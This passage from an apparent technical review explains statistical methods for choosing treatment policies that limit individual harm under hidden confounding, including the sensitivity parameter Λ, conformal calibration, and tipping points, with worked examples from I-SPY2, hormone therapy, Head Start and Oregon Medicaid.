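For outcomes of 0 or 1, each combination of patient group and current treatment gets a priority score, which is the average gain from switching to the group's best treatment divided by the worst-case harm of that switch. In one example, switching would raise the success rate from 15% to 65% in the first group and from 55% to 95% in the second. The first group's average gain is larger (50 points against 40), but so is its worst-case harm (15% against 5%). The scores are 3.3 for the first group and 8 for the second, so the second group switches first.

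The best policy moves patients directly to their group's best treatment, skipping the intermediate ones. Scauda and colleagues call this leapfrogging. When a group switches from a treatment with success rate a to one with success rate b, the worst-case harm is min(a, 1 − b), which never rises as b rises. The best treatment therefore offers the largest gain with no more worst-case harm than any alternative.

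For outcomes on a scale, this can fail. Suppose patients currently score 0 with probability 70% and 2 otherwise. On a first new drug everyone scores 1, and on a second, patients score 0 with probability 40% and 2 otherwise. The second drug has the higher average score, 1.2 against 1. But in the worst case, its average loss per patient, without letting gains offset losses, is 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the first drug. Leapfrogging is sure to be optimal only under further conditions, chiefly that for each possible score, the best treatment in each group gives at least as high a chance as any other of exceeding it.

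Scauda and colleagues apply the scores to data on 987 patients in ten arms of I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial that compares many drugs at once. A patient responds if the invasive cancer has disappeared by the time of surgery. Among patients with triple-negative cancer, 19% responded on the control treatment and 66% on pembrolizumab. Moving these patients off the control treatment ranks first by average gain, and also ranks first if the analyst assumes that the two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated. Ranking by worst-case harm puts three combinations of patient group and treatment in the top tier, all with the control treatment.

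These rankings are illustrations, not clinical advice. I-SPY2 adjusted its assignment probabilities as results came in, using finer biological markers than the analysis does. Comparisons of raw response rates within the broad subtypes may therefore be confounded, even though the trial was randomised. The groups are also small, and in simulations with the same group sizes, the estimated scores identified only about half of the three or six combinations with the highest true priority.

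### Decisions made over time

Doctors who treat chronic illness choose a treatment at every visit, and each choice affects the patient's later condition. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the approach to such sequences of decisions. Its example has four hypothetical patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two visits. Surgery at both visits gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than on medication. Surgery at only the first visit gives a total of 29 and halves the harm.

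Instead of setting a budget, they subtract a penalty from the outcome at each visit:

outcome − β · (harm rate compared with a reference treatment).

A standard learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total over time, with less weight on later visits. A larger β corresponds to a smaller harm budget, as with a single decision.

To calculate the harm rate, they assume a formula for how the two potential outcomes go together. If both outcomes follow bell curves and have a joint bell-curve distribution, the harm rate is

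Φ( (r′ − r) / √( s² + s′² − 2ρss′ ) ),

where r and s are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen treatment, r′ and s′ are those under the reference treatment, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If both standard deviations are 1 and the chosen treatment is better by 0.5 on average, the harm rate is 36% when ρ is 0, 31% when ρ is 0.5 and 13% when ρ is 0.9.

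Li, Wu and Shi prove that, with enough data, the learned policy causes about as much harm as the best policy under the same penalty. This guarantee is weaker than a harm budget because it assumes the formula and ρ are correct and does not cap the harm rate at a chosen level.

The method was applied to five years of monthly records for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With ρ set to zero, a policy that ignores harm has an average outcome score of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 27%. Setting β to 5 lowers the score by 16%, to 5.11, and the estimated harm rate by 70%, to 8%. The treatment choices recorded in the data do worse on both measures, with a score of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%.

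The table of results does not show how much these harm rates depend on ρ. The harm rate of the policy that ignores harm is 26.8% whether ρ is 0, 0.5 or 1, although it should vary with ρ under the formula. This suggests that the evaluation used a single value of ρ throughout. The definition of harm is also narrow, because it compares outcomes only at the visit where the doctor chooses a treatment. A drug counts as harmful if it makes patients feel worse this month but better for years afterwards, while a drug that makes them feel better this month but worse for years does not.

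Unconfoundedness is harder to defend for repeated decisions because it has to hold at every visit. Doctors change prescriptions after seeing how patients respond, and some of what they notice is never recorded. Missing information from one visit can bias the estimated effects of treatment on the patient's health at that visit and later.

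## Learning policies with a limit on harm under hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, start with the example of hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies had suggested that it protected women from heart disease, and in the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative the disease was 40% to 50% less common among users. The parallel randomised trial had to stop its hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously more frequent there. A policy learned from the observational records alone would have recommended the therapy to prevent heart disease.

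### Improving on an existing policy

Kallus and Zhou look for a policy that beats a baseline, such as treating nobody, whatever the hidden factors are. Like Zhao and colleagues, they let each treated person's weight, normally 1/e(x), vary within the range that Λ allows. Its limits are

1 + (1 − e(x)) / (Λ · e(x)) and 1 + Λ · (1 − e(x)) / e(x).

For each candidate policy, the analyst finds the weights that make its improvement over the baseline smallest. The analyst then picks the policy whose worst-case improvement is largest. The baseline's improvement over itself is always zero, so if the baseline is among the candidates, the chosen policy's worst-case improvement is at least zero.

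They prove that, with high probability, the true improvement is at least the calculated improvement minus an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The proof requires a limit on how complicated the policies can be, such as allowing only decision trees of fixed depth. It also assumes that Λ is large enough and that everyone had at least some minimum chance of each treatment, given both their recorded and hidden traits.

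The method is tested on partly simulated data built from the hormone studies, with policies learned from the observational part and evaluated on the trial. Policies that ignored hidden confounding did worse than the baseline. The robust policies could improve on the baseline under various assumed treatment effects.

A cap on each weight may be too cautious if hidden factors matter only for a few patients. For that case, Kallus and Zhou also cap the average distance between the correct weights and the usual ones.

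### Formulas in place of a search

The search for the worst weights has the flaw that Dorn and Guo found in earlier bounds on averages, so the resulting policies are more cautious than Λ requires. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) replace the search with formulas for the sharp limits and correct for errors in the fitted models. Jin, Xu and colleagues' method works if those errors shrink slightly faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size. Kallus and Zhou's guarantee needs a much more accurate propensity score, which rules out most machine learning methods. The derivations of both new estimators assume continuous outcomes, but Dorn and colleagues' extension handles yes-or-no outcomes.

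Hess and colleagues simulate data with a known Λ and give that value to the robust methods. The table lists the average improvement over random assignment, where higher is better.

| True Λ | Standard method, no allowance for hidden confounding | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

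The two robust methods, which allow for confounding, do worse than the standard one when there is little confounding (Λ = 2). They do much better than it at larger values of Λ, although the result at Λ = 16 varies a lot between runs.

Their second test uses a randomised stroke trial with four treatments. They created confounding by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with high blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with low blood pressure, then removing blood pressure from the records. If the four arms were equally large and blood pressure split each of them in half, these deletions changed the odds of any treatment by a factor of about two. Yet their method did best with Λ set to 24, so the best-performing Λ is not a good guide to the amount of confounding.

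### Gain over the status quo or the best guaranteed outcome

A cautious policy can maximise either the lowest average outcome that Λ allows or the lowest gain over the status quo. Without hidden confounding, both goals lead to the same policy, because the status quo has a fixed average and subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. With hidden confounding, the average outcome without treatment is uncertain, and Jin, Xu and colleagues show that the two policies can differ. If μ1⁻ is the lowest possible success rate with treatment, and μ0⁻ and μ0⁺ are the lowest and highest without it, the policy that maximises the lowest average outcome treats a group when μ1⁻ exceeds μ0⁻, while the policy that maximises the lowest gain treats it only when μ1⁻ exceeds μ0⁺.

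Suppose half the people in a group got the treatment, and 94% of them did well, compared with 88% of the untreated. With Λ = 3, the group's success rate would be at least 88% if everyone were treated and between 76% and 92% if no one were. The first policy treats this group because the worst-case success rate is higher with treatment (88%) than without it (76%). The second does not, because treatment could lower the success rate by four points, from 92% to 88%.

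The first criterion compares treating people in one possible world with not treating them in another. When half of each group was treated and outcomes are binary, it always picks the option with the higher observed success rate, however large Λ is, so using it on such data makes no allowance for hidden confounding.

Jin, Xu and colleagues also discuss a compromise by Pu and Zhang, which is to treat a group if its largest possible gain exceeds its largest possible loss. The average effect in this group lies between −4 and +20 points, so Pu and Zhang's rule would treat it.

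The choice matters in practice. Jin, Xu and colleagues study Head Start, an American preschool programme. A policy that ignores hidden confounding enrols no children, while their robust policy enrols those with lower family income and less educated mothers. Maximising the worst-case gain over no programme could not produce this result, because the worst-case gain is never larger than the ordinary estimate, so it must come from the other criterion or a different baseline. In their job-training application, by contrast, the ordinary policy trains nearly everyone, and the robust one becomes more selective as Λ grows, favouring people with more education but lower past earnings.

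Hess and colleagues describe the two objectives as equivalent, which is true only at Λ = 1. Their limit for comparing a policy with a baseline also subtracts worst cases computed separately for each. In a group with success rates of 90% among the treated half and 60% among the untreated half, treating nobody could be 17 points worse than treating nobody under their formula at Λ = 1.5, so the limit is valid but loose. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, fix the same problem for predictive measures such as accuracy, in settings where the outcome is visible only for people whom the existing policy selected. They compute the difference between two policies directly, so uncertainty about people whom both policies handle alike cancels out. The more uncertain those people's outcomes are, the more this narrows the range.

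Hess and colleagues found that Kallus and Zhou's method kept reverting to its baseline as they raised Λ, and they count this as a weakness. But reverting is right for a doctor who must justify departing from standard care, because at a large Λ the data no longer guarantee any gain.

None of these methods limits how many individuals the treatment harms. Kallus and Zhou promise that their policy will do no harm, meaning that its average outcome will be no worse than the baseline's. In the group with rates of 90% and 60%, the worst-case gain at Λ = 3 is still 6.7 points, so a policy that maximises it would treat everyone there, even though the treatment could harm 20% of them.

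### Adding the harm limit

When all confounders are measured, the best policy under a harm budget treats the groups with the largest average gain per unit of possible harm. Under Λ the rule has the same form, with the worst case of each quantity. A group's highest harm rate, h⁺, is the combined limit. With the same q0 and q1, its lowest average gain is

τ⁻ = e · (p1 − q0) + (1 − e) · (q1 − p0).

The policy with the highest guaranteed gain among those that are sure to respect the budget α treats people when

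τ⁻(x) > β · h⁺(x),

where the budget determines β as before. If a whole group sits exactly on the boundary, a lottery can decide which of its members get the treatment.

Jin and Egami prove the rule for Λ = 1, and Jin, Xu and colleagues prove the formula for τ⁻. Neither paper has the combined rule, but it follows in one more step. Λ limits hidden confounding in each group separately, so the worst cases in all groups can happen at once. The policy's lowest gain and highest harm are therefore the averages of π · τ⁻ and π · h⁺, and the proof for Λ = 1 then applies unchanged.

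This does not count confounding twice, because the lowest gain and the highest harm limit occur in the same hidden world. The gain is lowest when q0 is as high as possible and q1 is as low as possible, and neither change can lower the harm limit. The following population shows this for the group with rates of 90% and 60%, at Λ = 2.

| Type | Among 100 treated | Among 100 untreated |
|---|---|---|
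| Always well | 70 | 40 |
| Helped | 20 | 40 |
| Harmed | 10 | 20 |
| Never well | 0 | 0 |

In the table, as in the records, 90 of the treated and 60 of the untreated do well. No type is more than twice as common in one column as in the other. The treatment would raise the success rate from 70% to 85%, the smallest gain possible under Λ, and would harm 15%, the largest share possible under Λ.

Under the joint reading of Λ, which limits the odds of treatment for each of the four types, the highest harm rate and the lowest gain may not occur in the same world. In Peña's population at Λ = 2, the highest harm rate requires q1 to be at least 0.232, while the lowest gain requires it to be 0.225. The rule is then slightly too cautious but still safe.

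### Two groups and a budget of 8%

Suppose a population has two equally large groups, and half of each group was treated. In the first group, 90% of the treated and 60% of the untreated did well. In the second, 94% of the treated and 88% of the untreated did well. The limit on harm is 8%.

| Λ | First group: lowest gain, highest harm | Second group: lowest gain, highest harm | Highest harm if both are treated | Highest harm if only the first is |
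|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points, 10% | 6 points, 6% | 8% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 20.8 points, 12.5% | 2.5 points, 7.5% | 10% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 15 points, 15% | 0 points, 9% | 12% | 7.5% |
| 2.2 | 13.1 points, 16% | −0.9 points, 9.6% | 12.8% | 8% |
| 3 | 6.7 points, 20% | −4 points, 12% | 16% | 10% |

At Λ = 1, the policy can treat everyone, which uses up the harm budget exactly. At Λ = 1.5, the budget is large enough to treat only the first group in full. That group has priority despite its higher possible harm because it gains 1.67 points per point of possible harm, compared with 0.33 for the second group. The remaining budget would allow treatment of a randomly chosen 47% of the second group.

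Treating the first group alone stays within the budget up to Λ = 2.2. Above that, the policy can treat only part of the group, for example 80% at Λ = 3. A policy chosen only for its guaranteed average gain would treat the whole group until Λ reaches 4. A group's guaranteed gain is positive as long as Λ is below the larger of p1/p0 and (1 − p0)/(1 − p1), which is 4 for the first group and 2 for the second.

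Whether a policy stays within the budget also depends on the status quo, which so far has meant treating nobody. *Intervention effects based on potential benefit* (Levis, Ben-Michael and Kennedy, 2024) measures gain against the treatment people would get without intervention, and derives sharp bounds on such gains under sensitivity models. Here half of each group already gets the treatment, so treating everyone affects only the other half, and new harm is at most (1 − e) · min(p0, 1 − q1) in each group. Treating both groups would newly harm at most 6% of the population at Λ = 1.5 and would stay within the budget up to Λ = 2. The policy is the same, but this count leaves out people whom the treatment is already harming.

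### Testing each person under hidden confounding

In practice, an analyst must estimate both τ⁻ and h⁺. Jin and Egami's conformal method keeps a policy within its budget even if the estimates are poor, but it assumes unconfoundedness. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, developed a conformal method that allows for hidden confounding, but they use it to construct a set of values that contains a person's unseen outcome with a chosen probability. Combining the two ideas gives a policy with a harm limit under hidden confounding.

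The simplest version uses only data from people who got the treatment. Harm implies Y(1) = 0, so a policy rarely harms anyone if it rarely treats people who would do badly with the treatment.

The analyst first uses part of the data to build a score, such as the estimated ratio of τ⁻ to h⁺. The treated people in the rest of the data form the calibration set. Under hidden confounding they are not typical of the whole population, and nobody knows how much weight each should have. But person i's correct weight lies between the same two limits as in Kallus and Zhou's method:

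lᵢ = 1 + (1 − eᵢ) / (Λ · eᵢ) and uᵢ = 1 + Λ · (1 − eᵢ) / eᵢ.

Let S be the calibration people who did badly and score at least as high as the new person. The largest p-value that the limits allow gives the people in S and the new person their highest weights, and gives everyone else their lowest:

p = (u + sum of uᵢ over S) ÷ (u + sum of uᵢ over S + sum of lᵢ over the rest),

where u is the new person's own highest weight. The new person gets the treatment if p is at most α.

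Suppose the calibration set has 100 treated people from each of the two groups above, with 10 failures in the first and 6 in the second, and everyone in the first group scores higher than everyone in the second. With Λ = 1.5, the weights run from 1.67 to 2.5. For a new person from the first group, S has 10 members and p is 27.5/344.2, or 7.99%, which is just under the 8% budget, so the policy treats them. For someone from the second group, S has 16 members and p is 12.2%, so the policy does not treat them.

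Treating someone when p is at most α is the same as treating them when Jin, Ren and Candès's set for Y(1) excludes failure. They prove that, if the weights lie within the limits, the set misses the true value with probability at most α. Whenever the policy treats someone who would fail under treatment, the set has missed the true value. So the chance that a new person is treated and fails is at most α, and so is the chance that the treatment harms them. This limit on harm combines Jin, Ren and Candès's coverage theorem with Jin and Egami's use of failure as a stand-in for harm.

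The method is more cautious than the rule based on sharp limits. With a very large calibration set, it stops treating the first group once Λ passes 1.65, while the rule stops at 2.2. This is again because the weights in a group need not add up to the group's true size. Jin, Ren and Candès describe sharper worst-case weights that would add up correctly, but they leave the procedure for later work.

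Failure is also a poor proxy for harm when many people do badly with or without treatment. In Peña's population 55% of the treated die, so a method that uses only treated people would classify treatment as dangerous for almost everyone, although few people would have survived untreated. In such groups an analyst can follow Jin and Egami and calibrate on untreated people instead, swapping e and 1 − e in the weights. The proof still holds under the joint reading of Λ.

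In observational data the propensity score is unknown, so the guarantee is approximate rather than exact. Jin, Ren and Candès prove a limit on how much the guarantee weakens, which depends on how far the assumed lower limits on the weights lie above the true weights and how far the assumed upper limits lie below them. Errors in the propensity score don't weaken the guarantee if the true weights stay inside the limits. In simulations with strong hidden confounding (Λ up to 5), repeated 1,000 times per setting, their sets covered the unseen outcomes at least as often as promised, even with estimated propensity scores. Sets that ignored the confounding covered them less often than promised.

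They also use the method to find how much confounding could explain away the evidence that a treatment helped a particular person. In data on a programme meant to change students' mindsets, they found evidence of benefit at the 90% level that would still hold at Λ = 2 for 7.2% of students.

### What the guarantee covers

The policy treats and harms a new person with probability at most α, where the probability is over the random draw of both the calibration set and that person from the same population. This guarantee holds for every hidden factor that Λ allows and every pairing of the two potential outcomes.

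As with Jin and Egami's method, the limit applies to the whole population, on average over possible calibration sets. So with a limit of 8%, a policy that treats half the population could harm 16% of those it treats. Jin, Ren and Candès also have a procedure whose guarantee holds for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets, and it would carry over to harm in the same way.

If an analyst chooses too small a Λ, such as 2.2 when the true value is 3, treating the first group could harm 10% of the population instead of 8%. The possible harm rate rises by 2.5 percentage points for each unit of Λ, up to the assumption-free bound of 17.5%.

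**The population changes.** Suppose the first group makes up 70% of the population where the policy is used, instead of 50%. At Λ = 1.5, the highest possible harm from treating it rises from 6.25% to 8.75%. Both conformal papers show how to correct for this by multiplying each person's weight by the ratio of the new to the old frequency of their recorded characteristics.

That correction assumes that people with the same records are otherwise alike in both places, but a change in a hidden factor would violate this assumption. In Peña's population, the upper limit on harm at Λ = 2 is 13.7% when the unrecorded minority makes up 10% of people. In a town where that group makes up half, 20% of people would survive untreated, and the treatment could harm all of them. The analyst has no recorded characteristic to use in correcting for the difference.

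**The treatment changes.** The records describe the treatment as doctors gave it then, with their doses and follow-up. If the policy leads to a cheaper version or hurried care, treated patients' outcomes will change, and the old failure rates will no longer apply. Changing which patients doctors treat does not matter by itself, because it does not alter anyone's potential outcomes.

When a group rarely gets the treatment, its weights become large and uncertain. With a propensity score of 2% and Λ = 1.5, they range from about 34 to 75, so a few failures can rule out treating anyone similar. If the group never got the treatment, the data contain no information about its outcomes under treatment, and the only upper bound on its harm rate is the share who do well without treatment.

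A hidden reason for withholding treatment is more dangerous. Suppose a quarter of the first group has an allergy that is missing from the records. The drug would have killed these patients, but doctors noticed the allergy and never gave it to them, and all of them did well without it. This is compatible with the recorded success rates, but not with any finite Λ, because these patients' odds of treatment are zero. A policy based only on the records would treat them along with everyone else and harm at least 25% of the group, twice the 12.5% calculated at Λ = 1.5. The assumption-free bound of 35% for this group still holds.

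Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, studies worst-case average outcomes when a policy makes repeated decisions. Useful bounds are possible if hidden factors are drawn afresh each time, as with unexpected shocks to the oil supply. If they persist, as a patient's social and economic circumstances usually do, existing bounds are extremely conservative, even when confounding affects only one decision. He warns that assuming fresh hidden factors is unreasonable in many medical settings. A limit on individual harm over a course of treatment would face the same difficulty, and at every visit it would also be unknown how each patient's outcomes under different treatments are paired.

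## How much hidden confounding should be allowed for

Every bound on harm under hidden confounding depends on Λ or a similar number, and the records are consistent with any Λ of 1 or more. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) calls specifying plausible strengths for hidden confounding the main difficulty in sensitivity analysis. One view is that a number nobody can check should not decide who gets a treatment. The opposing view is that analysts who ignore hidden confounding have also chosen a number, because assuming unconfoundedness means setting Λ = 1. Since the records cannot determine Λ, researchers have looked for other evidence about it.

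### Reporting where the conclusion changes

Many analysts avoid choosing a value of Λ by raising it until their conclusion fails. They report the value at which this happens, called the tipping point, so that readers can judge whether hidden factors could be that strong.

In 2008 Oregon held a lottery among uninsured low-income adults on a waiting list and let the winners apply for Medicaid, the public insurance programme. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* analyses records of 22,170 of these adults. Assuming no hidden confounding, coverage raised the chance of an emergency-department visit between March 2008 and September 2009 by an estimated 15.8 percentage points. As more hidden confounding is allowed, the 95% confidence band first includes zero at a Λ of about 1.38 with one estimation method and 1.49 with another.

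Two methods give different tipping points for the same people because a tipping point also reflects how precisely the analyst estimates the limits. A larger sample would usually raise it without changing the confounding. We also can't tell from 1.38 alone whether it is large. People often enrol because they are ill, and ill people visit emergency departments, so a 38% shift in the odds of coverage seems quite possible here.

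The E-value is a tipping point stated as a risk ratio. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers report it for the confidence interval as well as the estimate, name specific confounders they may have missed, and compare it with known associations. Bonvini and Kennedy, and Duarte, state their tipping points as a share of confounded people, and readers still have to judge how large a share is plausible.

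### A harm budget has its own tipping point

Tipping points usually concern the sign of the average effect. Suppose half of a group of similar patients got a drug, 30% of the treated and 6% of the untreated did well, and the harm budget is 8%.

| Λ | Lowest average gain | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 6% |
| 1.67 | 16 points | 8% |
| 2 | 13.5 points | 9% |
| 3 | 8 points | 12% |
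| 5 | 0 points | 18% |

A report on the average effect would give a tipping point of 5, which sounds reassuring. The harm budget runs out at 1.67, when the drug still guarantees an average gain of 16 points. When few people do well untreated, as here, the two tipping points are

average effect: p1/p0, and harm budget: 1 + (α/p0 − 1)/e.

The success rate with treatment, p1, affects only the tipping point for the average effect. If the drug worked for 60% of the treated instead of 30%, that tipping point would double to 10, but the one for harm would stay at 1.67. A very effective drug can therefore look robust to hidden confounding even when its harm limit is fragile.

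The average effect can also reach its tipping point first. In Peña's population the harm rate cannot exceed 21.6% at any Λ, so a harm budget of 25% is always met, but the average effect could be negative once Λ passes 4.07. An analyst who has both a harm budget and a goal for the average outcome needs to report both tipping points.

### Comparing with recorded characteristics

Researchers often judge a tipping point by benchmarking, which means estimating how strongly the characteristics they recorded affect treatment. Jin and colleagues use this to set Λ for the preschool programme Head Start, where they have no trial or instrument. They estimate the chances that each of 3,826 children attends Head Start, another preschool or none. They then leave out one characteristic at a time, estimate the chances again and record how far each child's odds move. For each characteristic, they find the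 shift that only 5% of children exceed under each of the three options, and use the largest.

The results range from 1.5 for the child's sex to 3.6 for family income, and Jin and colleagues set Λ to 3.6. Their recommendation for Head Start is stable for Λ between 1.5 and 4, so the exact value matters little there. It would matter more for an upper limit on the harm rate, which keeps rising with Λ.

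This method can set the benchmark too low if a strong confounder was not measured. The second-largest value here is 2.6, for the mother's score on an aptitude test. If the survey had not asked about income, the benchmark would probably have been near 2.6, while income, then hidden, had a strength of 3.6. The 5% cut-off is also a judgement, because Λ is meant to hold for everybody. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) describes Λ as a constraint on the worst-case error in the weights, and a worst case is hard to estimate from a sample.

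Leaving out one characteristic can also understate its importance, because others stand in for it. If a survey records both income and wealth, the results may change little when either is left out. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) tests informal benchmarking in a simulation where a recorded and a hidden characteristic are identical. Even an analyst who knows that the two are equally strong gets sensitivity parameters that are too small. A formal procedure that corrects for the omission recovers the right values, but the analyst must still specify how the hidden characteristic compares with the recorded one.

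Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2025), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, ask which ways of making that comparison behave sensibly. In their setup, researchers record a randomly chosen half of a list of characteristics. A measure of how strong the hidden half is relative to the recorded half should approach 1 as the list grows, and it should rise if researchers record fewer characteristics. Diegert, Masten and Poirier prove that the most popular measure in economics, Emily Oster's, can approach any number. They found 12 papers in the top five economics journals in 2024 and 2025 that calculated it. Cinelli and Hazlett's measure, based on the variation a factor explains, meets both requirements.

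These proofs concern linear regression and do not show that a benchmark for Λ would pass. The random half is also a simplifying assumption, as Diegert and colleagues acknowledge. Real researchers record what seems important or is easy to measure, and a doctor's impression of a patient is hard to record, so its omission is not random. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) cautions that benchmarking cannot rule out confounding.

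### Building the comparison into the model

McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, make the comparison part of the assumption:

hidden confounding ≤ k × recorded confounding,

where the analyst varies k. They apply this to 5,000 births in Pennsylvania between 1989 and 1991. After adjustment, babies of mothers who smoked weighed an estimated 272 grams less. The most influential recorded characteristic was the parents' education, and leaving it out changed the estimate by 47 grams. The estimated effect would therefore survive hidden confounding five times as strong as that. Allowing for sampling error, it survives up to about three times.

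Part of the difference comes from uncertainty in the benchmark, since the 47-gram estimate has a 95% interval of 0 to 118. Most studies treat such benchmarks as exact. McClean and colleagues found that doing so overstated the robustness of the smoking effect when k was above 2 and could understate it when k was below 2. They also admit that an analyst could choose a weak benchmark to make the tipping point look large.

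The birth-weight version limits only the bias in an average effect, so it cannot give a harm limit. Another version can, because it limits the odds of treatment. If a change in any one recorded characteristic multiplies those odds by at most G, this version assumes that hidden factors multiply them by at most Γ = G^k, with Γ as in Rosenbaum's model. If G is 2 in the drug example, the average gain is guaranteed to stay positive until k reaches about 2.7. The harm budget is no longer guaranteed to hold once k reaches 0.8, so a hidden factor weaker than the strongest recorded one could break it.

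### Limits from an instrument

An instrument, such as a lottery for insurance, can set a lower bound on Λ. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* gives an example of a trial in which people may ignore their assignment. In the treatment group, 70% take the treatment, and 60% of these takers do well. In the control group, 30% take it anyway, and 45% of them do well. With no hidden confounding, the success rate if everybody took the treatment would be 60% in the first group and 45% in the second. But people were assigned to the groups at random, so the true rates must be equal, which means there is some hidden confounding.

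Some hidden confounding must therefore explain the gap. As Λ increases, the lowest possible rate in the first group falls and the highest possible rate in the second rises. They meet at 55.5% when Λ is 1.375, so any smaller Λ contradicts the data if assignment is a valid instrument.

In the Oregon data, the corresponding test rejects Λ = 1 (p = 0.03) but not 1.1 or 1.2. Failing to reject a value is weak support for it, because the test can miss a false value. In one simulated setting where Λ = 1 was false, the test rejected it in 24% of samples of 6,000 people and 71% of samples of 24,000. Using the lottery also narrows the limits on the effect of coverage and moves the tipping point to about 1.60.

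To help readers judge that figure, the paper translates it into outcomes. With no hidden confounding, an estimated 47.7% of these adults would visit an emergency department if all had coverage, and 32.0% if none did. With a Λ of 1.6, the first figure could be up to 10.6 percentage points lower or 7.3 higher, and the second up to 1.5 lower or 2.6 higher. Someone who knows these patients can discuss such ranges more easily than a ratio of odds, though the paper leaves that person to judge whether they are plausible.

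Jin and colleagues use an instrument differently, to pick a single Λ. Their job-training data come from a study that offered training at random to two-thirds of 9,223 applicants. About a third of those offered it did not take part. The random offer serves as the instrument, and it gives limits on the effect of training without assuming unconfoundedness. Jin and colleagues choose the smallest Λ whose lower limit is no higher than the instrument's for 80% of applicants. This Λ is 2.5 when the limit is on the gain from training and 4.5 when it is on earnings with and without training.

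The procedure measures how wide the instrument's bounds are, not how much confounding there is, and its two values for the same applicants are a sign of this. The bounds would be wide even if participation had nothing to do with people's prospects, because so many declined the offer. The calibrated values are also too strict to be useful. The policy that maximises the guaranteed gain trains almost nobody once Λ reaches 1.5, and the one that maximises the guaranteed outcome trains about 5% of applicants at 2.5. The policies that Jin and colleagues describe in detail use a Λ of 2 or less.

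### Comparison with a trial

A trial of the same treatment gives more direct evidence. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) calculates the range of average effects that the observational records allow at each Λ. If the trial's estimate lies outside that range by more than sampling error can explain, that Λ is rejected as too small. The smallest Λ not rejected is a lower bound on the true Λ, with 95% confidence in large samples.

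They apply this to the Women's Health Initiative, where the trial contradicted the observational data on hormone therapy. One hidden confounder was the time since a woman started the therapy. They compare the minimum Λ with the tipping point of the observational result twice, first including women who had used hormones for up to 20 years and then including only women who had not used them before.

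| Outcome | Women included | Tipping point | Minimum Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Up to 20 years of use | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke | Up to 20 years of use | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.052 |

If the minimum strength of hidden confounding exceeds the tipping point, it is enough to overturn the observational finding. The minimum is below the tipping point only for heart disease among women with no previous use, and only by 0.008. It exceeds the tipping point for stroke in the same women, which fits the view of some experts that further confounders for stroke remain.

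The true Λ may be far above the minimum. In Peña's population, even a trial of unlimited size would give a minimum of 1.12, although Λ is 1.36 for the outcome without treatment and 4.75 for the hidden factor. The method also assumes that similar people respond alike on average in both studies. If they don't, the method can count the difference as confounding. For patients unlike any in the trial, the confounding could be arbitrarily strong. An analyst most needs Λ for these patients, because the trial supplies the two averages for the others.

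De Bartolomeis and colleagues point out that their test also misses confounding that cancels out in the average effect. Such confounding can still raise the possible harm rate. In the drug example, if 12% of the treated would have done well untreated, instead of 6%, and 36% of the untreated would have done well on the drug, instead of 30%, the success rates in the whole group are 33% with the drug and 9% without it. A trial would find a gain of 24 points, the same as in the records, so the minimum Λ would be 1. But the true Λ is 2, and the drug could harm 9% of the group, which is over the budget.

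Comparing each arm between the trial and the records would reveal the problem, since 9% of untreated patients would do well in the trial, compared with 6% in the records. This requires assuming that similar patients in the two studies have the same success rates in each arm, which is stronger than assuming only the same average gain.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 observational analyses, each with the randomised trial it was designed to imitate. The pooled ratio of the observational effect to the trial effect was 0.97 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.03). The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the observational design followed the trial closely.

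These figures are encouraging about observational research on average, but they do not justify a small Λ in any one study. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the pooled ratio, and 18 of the 106 pairs had ratios outside the range from 0.70 to 1.43. Researchers ran all the imitations after the trial results were out, and only about a third of the studies had registered a protocol. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those observational studies markedly overstated the benefit for mortality, with a ratio of 1.31.

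Observational studies and trials can also disagree for reasons other than hidden confounding. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* examines a project that used insurance claims to imitate 32 trials. Wang and colleagues report that three features accounted for much of the disagreement: treatment that began in hospital, patients who stopped earlier drugs on entering the trial, and drugs that took time to work. An analyst who converted the whole gap into a Λ would wrongly attribute the effects of these features to hidden confounding.

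### The dispute over Λ = 1

Critics of Λ are right that it is hard to choose precisely. In the drug example, the harm budget is met at Λ = 1.6 but not at 1.7, and no one could explain why one value is more plausible than the other. An analyst who wants the drug approved can pick 1.6. Jin and colleagues call the choice of Λ "an important yet unresolved issue". With unconfoundedness, doctors can at least say whether they used anything that the records leave out.

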